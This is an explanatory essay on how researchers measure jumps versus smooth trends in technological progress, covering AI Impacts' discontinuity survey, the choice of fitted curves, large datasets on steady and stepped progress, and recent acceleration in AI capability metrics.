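# Jumps and smooth trends in measured technological progress

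## What counts as a jump in measured progress?

Researchers who study technological change often track a single measure over many years, such as the speed of the fastest ship, the price of a book or the rating of the best chess program. Some of these measures improve so steadily that a straight line through earlier values would have predicted later ones, while others improve very slowly for centuries and then jump.

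*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on histories of technological progress that AI Impacts, a research group, collected to help people think about the future of AI. Computer chess improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. The best explosives, by contrast, went from roughly half as powerful as TNT to about twice as powerful over about a thousand years, then jumped to around 4,500 times as powerful with nuclear weapons in 1945, comparing equal weights.

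People who forecast AI care about the difference because it affects how much warning they get. If an ability arrives along a steady trend, anyone watching the trend can anticipate it and prepare. With a jump, the same ability can arrive years earlier than the trend suggested.

A *metric* is a number that tracks how well a technology performs. The *record* is the best value reached so far, so a plot of records never goes down (or never goes up, for metrics like cost where lower is better). The *trend* is a curve that researchers fit to past records and extend forward, usually a straight line or constant percentage growth. A *jump*, which much of the literature calls a discontinuity, is a new record far better than the trend predicted for that date. A *change in growth rate* is a lasting change in the slope of the trend, which can happen with or without a jump.

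Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the metric. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took over a week. That was an enormous jump in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But Grace points out that ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so the cable made no progress on a metric for long documents.

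### Measuring the size in years

A gain of 10% would be remarkable in a metric that had barely moved for a century and dull in one that doubles every year. AI Impacts therefore gives the size of a jump in years: the time the old trend would have needed to cover the distance between the predicted record and the actual one. For a linear trend, which adds the same amount each year,

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\text{actual record} - \text{predicted record}}{\text{yearly gain}}$$

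For an exponential trend, which adds the same percentage each year, the calculation is the same after taking logarithms, because logarithms turn constant percentage growth into a straight line. With a yearly growth rate of *g*,

$$\text{size in years} = \frac{\ln(\text{actual record}) - \ln(\text{predicted record})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Suppose the last record was 100 and next year's is 210. If the metric had been gaining 5 a year, the trend predicts 105, and the jump is (210 − 105) / 5 = 21 years. If it had been growing by 5% a year, the trend also predicts 105, but the jump is ln(210/105) / ln(1.05), or about 14 years. The second figure is about a third smaller because the exponential trend gains more each year and so would have reached 210 sooner.

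AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* does the same calculation in a different order. It converts all the progress since the last record into years of progress at the old trend, then subtracts the years that actually passed. In its example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new record of 800 units represents 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stalls for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once shows no jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

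The arithmetic is easy, and most of the judgement is in choosing the trend. The AI Impacts researchers used the average rate between the latest record and an earlier one they picked by eye. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep, they might compare a 1992 record only with the slope since 1967. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless the data very clearly showed another shape, and leaned towards exponential when unsure. They generally accepted a new, faster trend only after two surprising records in a row.

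Rules like these find many "jumps" in short or noisy data, where no trend line is very reliable. So a researcher also used informed judgment, rather than a statistical test, to decide whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed *robust*. Ten events in its survey produced robust jumps of a century or more.

The size of a jump also depends on how often progress is measured. A rocket passes through every altitude on its way up, so strictly speaking the altitude record never jumps. AI Impacts sampled it roughly once a year, and Grace notes that a different interval would have given jumps of different sizes.

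### The choice of curve

Records for travelling round the world show how the size of a jump depends on the curve. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* measures four breaks in that series twice, once with a linear method, which counts every day saved as equal, and once with a logarithmic method, which counts every halving of the time as equal.

| Year | What changed | Size, linear (years) | Size, logarithmic (years) |
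|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | Later voyagers followed the first two explorers | 203 | 240 |
| 1870 | Liners and trains replaced big expeditions | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931 | Aircraft replaced ships | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth | 1 | 27.5 |

The data are thin before 1870, and Sempere trusts the 1931 figures most. The 1961 row is odd because Gagarin cut the record about eighteenfold, but the linear method counts this as a single year of progress. Aircraft had been taking around six hours a year off a record of little more than thirty hours. At that rate the record would soon have reached zero, so no spacecraft, however fast, could have been more than a few years ahead of the linear trend.

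The steamship *Great Eastern* is a harder case, because a careful person might well have chosen the curve that makes its jump look smaller. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and at its launch in 1858 it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. No long series exists for the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the biggest British warships as a stand-in. That seems reasonable, since the *Persia*, the world's largest ship three years earlier, was only slightly bigger than those warships. The *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend through the warship data in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years ahead in displacement (the ship's weight).

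The warships do not follow that trend very well, though. Judged against the usual linear and exponential curves, they show eleven jumps of more than ten years in tonnage alone between 1637 and 1876, and when progress outruns a curve eleven times the curve is probably wrong. A hyperbola does better. On a hyperbola the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, until the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. The one that AI Impacts fitted to tonnage has the form

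$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

where *c* and *d* are constants. Measured against it, no warship is as much as ten years early, and the *Great Eastern* goes from about 400 years ahead to 11 or 13, depending on whether the comparison uses tonnage or displacement.

Eleven years is also the largest jump the tonnage curve could have shown for a ship of any size, because the curve reaches infinity in about 1869, eleven years after the launch.

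The hyperbola fit past ship sizes better, but it wrongly predicted that ships would become infinitely large in 1869. Nobody built a longer ship than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, or one of greater gross tonnage until 1901. Someone fitting curves in 1857 could not have known that the forecast would fail. Grace keeps the ship on the list of large robust jumps, but is unsure what to make of such a large ship appearing so close to the date at which the curve reached infinity. Sempere avoids the problem by measuring how long the ship held the record for length, which was 41 years. This method doesn't require a curve, but nobody could have known the result until 1899.

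A jump is therefore always relative to some curve, and anyone who reports a jump should also give the curve. Some jumps are large relative to more than one plausible curve. On the rounded figures for explosives given above, nuclear weapons were about three million years ahead of a linear trend and about 5,600 years ahead of an exponential one, so they count as a jump on either trend.

When the choice of curve does determine what counts as a jump, one remedy is to test which curve would have forecast best. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four metrics of AI capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data only and scored it on later results. This is fairer than choosing a curve by eye, but on each of the three metrics that had sped up, several accelerating curves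 did about equally well.

### Speed, slope and inputs

A metric that doubles every year rises about a thousandfold in a decade, but this fast growth includes no jump if it stays on trend. Explosives, by contrast, barely improved for a thousand years before making a single leap in 1945. Fast growth also makes any surprise smaller when it is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The *Great Eastern* was four centuries ahead because the exponential trend for warships rose by less than half a percent a year. In a metric that doubles annually, a ship six times larger than expected would be about two and a half years early.

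A jump in level is also different from a change in slope, although sparse data can make them look alike. Suppose the metric that stood at 100 and gained 5 a year starts gaining 20 a year instead. Its level never jumps, but if the next measurement comes six years later, it will be 220 against a prediction of 130, and the formula gives a jump of 18 years. Only more frequent or later measurements can distinguish the two. After a pure jump, the metric goes back to gaining 5 a year from its new level, whereas after a change in slope it keeps moving further from the old trend line.

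Faster growth after a jump can matter far more than the jump itself. AI Impacts measured a large jump in the brightest artificial light in 1943, from flashes in argon gas, though Grace does not consider the jump robust. Around that time, however, growth in brightness rose from about half a percent a year to an average of 90% a year over the following 65 years, enough to multiply brightness by about a billion billion.

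A recent AI case looks like a change in slope with no separate jump. Pretraining loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) reports this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight segments to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. After eight months, the new line is already about four years ahead of the old one, although no single model made a jump.

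Epoch AI's data suggest both a jump in level and a faster trend. The curve that forecast best across its three accelerating metrics had separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. They began to appear in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was still falling at its slow early rate. The metrics disagree because they measure different things. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems, among other things.

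The data sometimes can't show whether progress jumped once or became faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mainly estimates that the benchmark scores of the AI company's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With only the publicly released models on the chart, a reader could argue for one step up at the model called Mythos and no change in slope. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading but argues that the company's unreleased models rule it out. There could also have been both a step and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart, and a jump at Mythos followed by a slope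 1.63 times the old one also fit the points quite well. Outsiders can't do much more to settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

All the jumps so far have been jumps over calendar time. Progress can also be measured against inputs, meaning the money, labour or computing power that go into it. In the earlier example, the record went from 100 to 210 in a year. If every million dollars of research had always bought 5 units, and the field had always spent a million a year, one project could have produced that rise by spending 22 million in a single year. That would be a 21-year jump over time, but the new record would be exactly on the old line when plotted against total spending.

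Nuclear weapons are partly an example of this. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The power of a bomb for its weight rose more than two-thousandfold, but Grace reports that, on very uncertain cost estimates, nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect. For similar reasons, AI Impacts wanted the ratings of Go programs "adjusted for hardware", in a research suggestion that Sempere quotes. A program that wins because it runs on far more computers has not improved in the same way as one that plays better on the same machine.

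The break in OpenAI's loss may be partly of this kind. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to AI automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) makes a similar case from public information, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that a model from around March 2026 then combined the delayed gains. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described this as two years of research bearing fruit together. gw treats the backlog as the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain. Testing it would require data on the computing power and research effort behind each model, but the published chart gives only loss and dates.

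According to the passages that The Indian Express quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, and attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems helping with the research. Anthropic's progress therefore broke from its past trend relative to training compute, but it may not have done so relative to research labour if the work of those AI systems counts as labour.

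## How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts spent about five years looking for jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. (Grace's separate account gives 37 trends in one place and 38 in others.) The ten events mentioned earlier, each with a robust jump of more than a century, come from this survey. They don't show how common such jumps are in technology generally, because the researchers mostly looked where they expected to find them.

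### How the researchers chose and judged trends

Researchers at AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and others from searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts also offered bounties for strong historical examples, of $50 to $500 each according to Discover magazine. At the end of 2019, the researchers had still not examined, or not finished examining, around fifty suggestions.

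For each suggestion they took up, the AI Impacts researchers looked for historical data on a metric that the technology might have improved. In their invented example, someone reports that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, and the researchers might then look for data on the hooks' strength, their yearly cost, or how many fish one hook could catch. They dropped many suggestions for lack of data. They also left out metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

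They then extended each trend as described above and noted every record that arrived at least ten years early. They tested a record only if it had at least two earlier data points. Where sources gave a range, they used the lowest figure, which makes that record's own jump smaller but can make the next one bigger.

This procedure identified 88 jumps of ten years or more, including 39 of a century or more. Grace then judged which were robust, requiring a larger jump when the trend was more ambiguous. Of the 88, 20 passed, including 14 of the 39 large ones.

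A very large jump isn't always robust. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structure ever built, but Grace doesn't count that jump as robust. The all-time record had barely risen since the pyramids, so almost any much taller tower would have been thousands of years ahead of the trend. Grace does count the tower's jump as robust against the trend in the tallest freestanding structure existing at the time, though it was only 54 years ahead of that trend.

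### The ten events

These are the ten events with robust jumps of more than a century, with sizes from AI Impacts' case studies.

| Year | Event | Metric | Size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
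| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Same | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
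| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The figure for nuclear weapons is higher than the 5,600 years given earlier, which came from rounded data.

Ten events produced 14 jumps because some of them set records on several metrics. The pyramid counts three times, in overlapping trends for the height of structures. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for tonnage and displacement. The transatlantic flight also counts twice, for passengers and military payloads.

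Five more events produced robust jumps of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* in 1860, the Eiffel Tower in 1889, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft in 1956, pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009. Another 48 events produced jumps that Grace did not judge robust. Eighteen of the 38 trends had no jump of ten years or more. These include the bandwidth of transatlantic cables, the energy of particle accelerators and the ratings of chess programs.

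### Rare jumps and a large share of progress

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. An average trend had such a jump in about 0.1% of years, but these jumps supplied about 14% of total progress. Rare jumps can add this much if they are large. Suppose a metric gains one unit a year for 1,000 years and also makes a single jump of 163 units. It has jumped in 0.1% of years, but the jump accounts for 163 of its 1,163 units of progress, or 14%.

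The 14% average includes trends with no large robust jump. Among trends with at least one, the share was 38%. Jumps are also rarer per year than per new record, because most years bring no new record. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps.

The yearly rate also depends on how one averages. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 1,900 years. Their rates are 1% and 0%, so the average is 0.5%, but pooling the years gives one jump in 2,000 years, or 0.05%. For the actual survey, pooling gives around 0.02%, mostly because a few series start thousands of years ago, in periods with little progress and few data.

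Both figures are poor guides to how often modern technologies jump. Nine of the ten events happened after 1850, and they account for 11 of the 14 large robust jumps. The 38 trends together contain at most about 8,400 years of data since 1800, so the pooled rate for that period is at least 0.13% a year. Grace sees no obvious increase in the rate over that period. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including the smaller ones, had happened by 1960.

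### A clear case and a doubtful one

The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt is a very clear example of a jump. In the data Grace used, the height of the tallest structure rose from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years. The pyramid then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had built four more record-breaking pyramids, the last 146.5 metres tall. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

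The early records are certainly incomplete. Grace also suspects that thirteen metres is too low for the previous record holder, a flat platform in Mesopotamia with a temple on top that looks about as tall as the platform. But doubling that record to 26 metres would still leave the pyramid well over a thousand years ahead of an exponential trend. The second pyramid in the series, at Meidum, was another thousand years ahead, but Grace doesn't count this jump as robust, because it is unclear what the trend should be after the first jump.

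The cotton gin is a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, and many people credit the American inventor Eli Whitney's 1793 version with transforming the cotton industry. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that Whitney's gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton ginned per person per day. The paper has no usable figure for his original machine, only for improved copies that appeared within about two years, so it guesses how much of the gain came from the original.

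Two lesser-known machines look far more revolutionary on the same metric. A foot-powered gin in 1747 and Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin in 1788 each come out more than a thousand years ahead. The researchers suspect that their data are missing earlier machines. Most of the data are second-hand or third-hand claims from the 1700s, and the researchers had to judge which were credible.

Other evidence makes Whitney's gin look less dramatic. American cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on much the same trend. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but some growers kept using foot gins for at least another sixty. Whitney's machine damaged the fibre, so it was not better for every purpose. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book supplied much of the data, argues that the gin's history in America was one of continuity. None of this rules out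 a moderate jump, but it differs greatly from the popular story.

### Where jumps appeared

AI Impacts sorted its metrics partly by how close they come to measuring a technology's main purpose. A *feature* is good to have but isn't the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. A *performance* metric comes closer to it, such as the amount of cotton a worker can gin in a day. The researchers also separated metrics of usable products from technical metrics of basic physical quantities. The counts below include jumps that were not robust.

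| Type of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

Taken together, the 22 trends that are not product features averaged 0.7 jumps each.

Some of this gap comes from counting similar trends separately. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists 25 jumps in four height trends, but only 13 structures produced them. If all four trends belong among the product features, removing them lowers the average from 4.6 to 4.0. The 17 jumps in the two British warship trends disappear when measured against the hyperbola described earlier, and removing those trends as well lowers the average to about 3.1. That is still more than four times the average for other metrics, so double counting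 and a badly chosen curve don't explain most of the gap.

Researchers may also find more jumps in some metrics than in others because some are easier to measure. A building's height is easier to find out than a cotton gin's cost-effectiveness, so researchers are more likely to notice a jump in height. AI Impacts found no jumps in the three metrics that came closest to overall value, but those were also particularly hard to measure. How much effort people put into improving each metric might matter too.

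Ten trends looked linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. About half of the twenty trends that kept one shape throughout had any. We would expect this if some of the measured jumps appeared only because the fitted curve didn't match the trend.

The pattern with the most practical importance is that sharp changes in growth rate often coincided with jumps. Grace found a sharp change in the growth rate of 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. The Fairey Delta 2, for example, was 19 years ahead of the trend in airspeed, and annual growth in the speed record rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour at around the same time. If the relationship is real, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress.

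Grace made this count at a glance, though, and recommends checking it before relying on it. Sparse data may also explain part of the overlap, since it can make a steeper trend look like a jump.

### How far to trust the counts

The researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps, so the 32% can't be the rate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound for similar trends. They may not be a true upper bound, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps outside that period.

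Counting similar trends separately makes the number of jumps less meaningful, so Grace prefers to count events. Counting them separately doesn't inflate the 32%, though. Large robust jumps occurred in nine of the survey's 21 areas, or 43%. Grouping by area reduces the height trends and the ship trends to one area each, but it also shrinks areas without such jumps, like telecommunications and syphilis, so the share goes up.

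Calling a jump "robust" takes a lot of personal judgement. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists eight jumps in the longest bridge span, five of which held up in informal tests with different straight trend lines. One of the five, the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834, was 403 years ahead of the trend, about three times as far ahead as the George Washington Bridge. Yet Grace includes only the George Washington Bridge among the ten events, because it is the only one that seems clearly unusual given such an uneven history. That is reasonable, but someone else could easily have chosen differently. Grace wouldn't be surprised if further work changed one or two of the ten events, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three.

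The survey is also limited as a guide to forecasting. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, explains that the team mainly described what happened and did not test what a forecaster would have predicted at the time. Before transatlantic flight, the speed of steamships could have been growing linearly or exponentially. Later voyages made the linear trend look right, and the first flight was about 500 years ahead of that trend. A forecaster in 1919 might well have chosen an exponential and been wrong by much less. Similarly, the second telegraph cable performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day, and looks like a leap largely because the first one worked so badly.

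Some of the jumps also have little to do with better technology. Korzekwa's *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022) argues that many records for ships and buildings fell mainly because somebody had the means and the desire to build something big with existing materials and methods. So the survey includes some events that don't belong in an estimate of how often a discovery suddenly makes new things possible.

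Korzekwa also found that many famous advances followed a period of fast but little-known progress, which shrank the jump or removed it. Many of the suggestions that AI Impacts received probably failed for this reason. This is also a reason for caution about jumps with thin early data, since a missing predecessor makes a jump look larger than it was.

### A less selective sample

One way to reduce selection bias is to start from a list that someone else made for another purpose. Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) does this with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology. Sempere read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had jumps that seemed big.

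Sempere did not calculate sizes in years, so "big" here is a looser standard than AI Impacts' "large and robust". If a third of the twelve would meet the stricter standard, that leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounds to about 10%. That share is a guess, but a reply from a researcher on the AI Impacts investigation provides a small check. The researcher said the team had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, and the team had confirmed three of those, all large and robust. At that rate, about five of Sempere's twelve would meet the stricter standard, or 10% of the list.

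The same researcher pointed out that some entries on the list are broad, like robotics, and others narrow, like condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it is more likely to include one that jumped. Sempere rechecked the data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad ones.

Among technologies that jumped, excluding printing, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at some point, and about 0.1% a year for technologies in general. AI Impacts also arrived at 0.1%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sempere combined a lower share of technologies that jump with a higher yearly rate over a much shorter period.

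Sempere also thinks that the robustness test excludes real jumps when the data are poor, such as the fall in book prices after the European printing press. Grace agrees that prices seem to have dropped sharply. But they had apparently dropped by a similar amount not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so a second drop was not clearly outside the trend. Both can be right, since the press could have changed book production enormously even if the price record is too unclear to prove a jump.

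Some readers rejected the whole exercise. One told Sempere that a researcher with enough hindsight and enough metrics can make almost anything look continuous, and suggested asking instead whether a change surprised large groups of people and their leaders. Another objected to Korzekwa that nuclear weapons look ordinary when measured by explosive power per dollar, even though their energy density transformed military strategy. These objections weaken the percentages more than the list of events. Adding dozens of metrics on which nothing happened would lower the 32%, and adding variations on explosive power would raise it, but nuclear weapons would still be thousands of years ahead of trend in explosive power for their weight.

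## Do larger datasets show steady gains or steps?

AI Impacts chose most of its trends because someone suspected a jump in them. Other researchers have collected larger datasets for different purposes, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that technologies improve at a steady percentage rate for decades. Others find *steps*, which are sudden improvements separated by periods of little change. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers looked at different lengths of time.

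### Steady growth over decades

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) found roughly exponential growth in all 28 areas of technology it studied. In each area, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over time accounted for more than 70% of the variation (an *r²* above 0.7). Growth rates ranged from 3% to 65% a year, according to a summary of this research in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017).

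Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, conclude that nobody has shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. They suggest that apparent jumps in fast-improving areas may come from missing data. If a metric doubles every year and two data points are three years apart, the second will be eight times the first even with steady growth. AI Impacts' method avoids this mistake because it subtracts the years that passed between data points.

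But a good exponential fit doesn't rule out jumps. Suppose a metric is flat for ten years, jumps once, and is flat for another ten. A straight line through its logarithm has an r² of about 0.75, whether the jump is twofold or a thousandfold, so this metric would pass the 0.7 test. With three equal, evenly spaced jumps, r² rises to about 0.94. Magee and colleagues note that even their best fits are not perfect, and treat the exponential as a foundation for more complicated curves.

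The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database is another large collection, mostly of costs. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) took most of its data from there. Of the paper's 66 technologies, 53 became significantly cheaper over time. Costs fell by about 2% a year for milk, 10% for solar panels, 39% for transistors and 57% for DNA sequencing. But coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, and nuclear electricity in the United States became more expensive.

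Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 technologies without statistically significant improvement, a rule that would also remove some jumps. A cost that stays flat apart from one sudden fall always fails their test, however large the fall, because its average yearly change is only as large as the statistical uncertainty in that average. The rule probably removed no famous jumps here, since the dropped technologies include crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, but a sample chosen this way can't show that such jumps are rare.

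### Steps and plateaus

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that the technologies improved in steps, with little improvement in between. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) introduced a forecasting model based on this pattern, called Step And Wait. The model predicts the size of a technology's next step and the wait before it, using that technology's history and the typical pattern in others.

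They tested it on the last five years of data for 25 technologies, including lamps, printers and batteries. Its median error was 0.20, less than half the exponential curve's 0.45. Predicting no change did almost as well, with an error of 0.24. Plateaus were so common that assuming no progress over five years was more accurate than assuming steady growth. But the forecasts all covered roughly the same period, 2005 to 2009, so this is closer to one test than to 25 independent ones.

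M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, looked for steps in a much larger dataset of 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronic-component distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. They studied 29 capabilities closely. A capability is one number in a product's specification, such as the clock speed of a memory chip. For each year, they took the 99th percentile of products released that year, or the 1st percentile where lower is better, and treated the best of these yearly values so far as the record.

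A year counted as an advance if the record improved by more than about 26%, and an unbroken run of such years counted as one episode. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. That share stayed between 72% and 83% for thresholds from about 12% to a doubling.

Among the 73 advances with data for the two years after the first, the first year supplied on average 79.3% of the three-year gain, measured in logarithms. Perfectly steady growth would give 33%.

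The 26% threshold misses slower progress, though. A capability that improved by 20% every year would double in under four years with no advance recorded. Missing data can also create false steps. If a capability grows by 15% a year and one year is missing, the next measured rise is 32%, which counts as a one-year advance. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that gaps can distort the timing, and that identifying the mechanism would require a comparison with models of smooth progress. Their results are good evidence that large advances in these components were usually brief, but they don't measure what share of all progress came from large advances.

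### Counting attempts instead of years

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, measured progress by the number of attempts people had made. They collected 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks from nine sources:

- superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks and contests in computational biomedicine
- Kaggle and TopCoder data-science competitions, and programming contests on very hard computational problems
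- Formula 1 racing, and laboratory experiments in which chains of people tried to improve a wheel.

An attempt sets a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task, by any margin. In all nine sources, many records came soon after the previous one, but most attempts fell within a few very long gaps between records. Records also came in clusters. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the remaining wait was likely to be.

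Real records accumulated faster than in one simple model and slower than in another. In the slower model, each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so the *n*th attempt has a 1/*n* chance of being the best so far. That gives about seven records in the first 1,000 attempts and about two more in the next 9,000. In the faster model, every attempt has the same chance of setting a record, so ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many records.

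Yin and Wang explain this pattern with a model in which each solution has many components. Some attempts replace all of them, while others keep the best existing solution and try to improve one component. Once that component improves, people move on to another, which may still be easy to improve, so one record often leads quickly to more. When the number of attempts *n* is large, the expected number of records grows roughly in proportion to *n* / ln *n*.

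If this explanation is right, people should break records more often when they can see and copy the best solution. In the programming contests, contestants broke records about 2.3 times as often when solutions were public as when they were hidden. This supports the idea that many records come from small changes to the best solution.

None of this shows how large the improvements were, because a tiny gain counts the same as a huge one. Plateaus are also measured in attempts rather than years. A thousand attempts without a record would take ten years in a field that makes 100 attempts a year, but a month in one that makes 12,000. In a busy field, a long plateau might not show up on a yearly chart.

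### Steps inside a steady trend

If a metric doubles in one step every two years and stays flat in between, monthly measurements show a long plateau and then a sudden doubling, while a plot over several decades shows growth of about 41% a year, because 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2.

Each doubling is only two years of progress on the long trend. More generally, if each step multiplies the metric by *J* and the steps come *T* years apart, the long trend grows by ln *J* / *T* a year on a logarithmic scale. A step is therefore worth

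$$\frac{\ln J}{\ln J / T} = T \text{ years}$$

of progress. AI Impacts' method would find no jump here at all, because the two years of progress took two years to arrive.

A technology's progress can look both stepped and steady. In Sood and colleagues' data, the storage density of optical discs improved about 3.6-fold per step, with an average wait of about 11 years. That is 12 or 13% a year, and an exponential curve fitted to the same technology gives about the same rate. Magnetic storage had much smaller steps, of about 42% every 15 months, so its progress would look smooth if measured every five years.

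Even Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, contains steps. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) found that transistor density on Intel's processors rose in six waves between 1959 and 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. Six tenfold gains in 54 years average about 29% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about nine years. Each wave took about six, so the chips gained only about three years on the long trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts calls substantial.

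Some plateaus last much longer. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows 11 data series with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which often lasted decades. The researchers picked out these periods by eye. Twenty years of data on one of these technologies might show only steady growth, or no progress at all. Some information technologies, by contrast, sped up over very long spans, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

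Whether progress looks steady or stepped also depends on the metric. Many of Farmer and Lafond's figures are average costs over a year, which can hide sudden changes. M'Hamdi and Jeong tracked the best components, and for a typical capability only about 1.5% of products came within 25% of the record. A new chip can suddenly raise the record while the average buyer's chip changes little.

Looking over a longer period can't remove every jump, however. No ordinary plateau could account for the one that nuclear weapons caused.

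### How far ahead a trend can predict

Farmer and Lafond built a forecasting model that allows for both a steady trend and irregular progress. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year *t*. Their model is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the cost is falling, and $n_t$ is a random shock. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a breakthrough halves the cost of a technology, the next forecast starts from the new cost and continues at the usual rate. A fixed trend line would instead predict that the cost will return to the old line.

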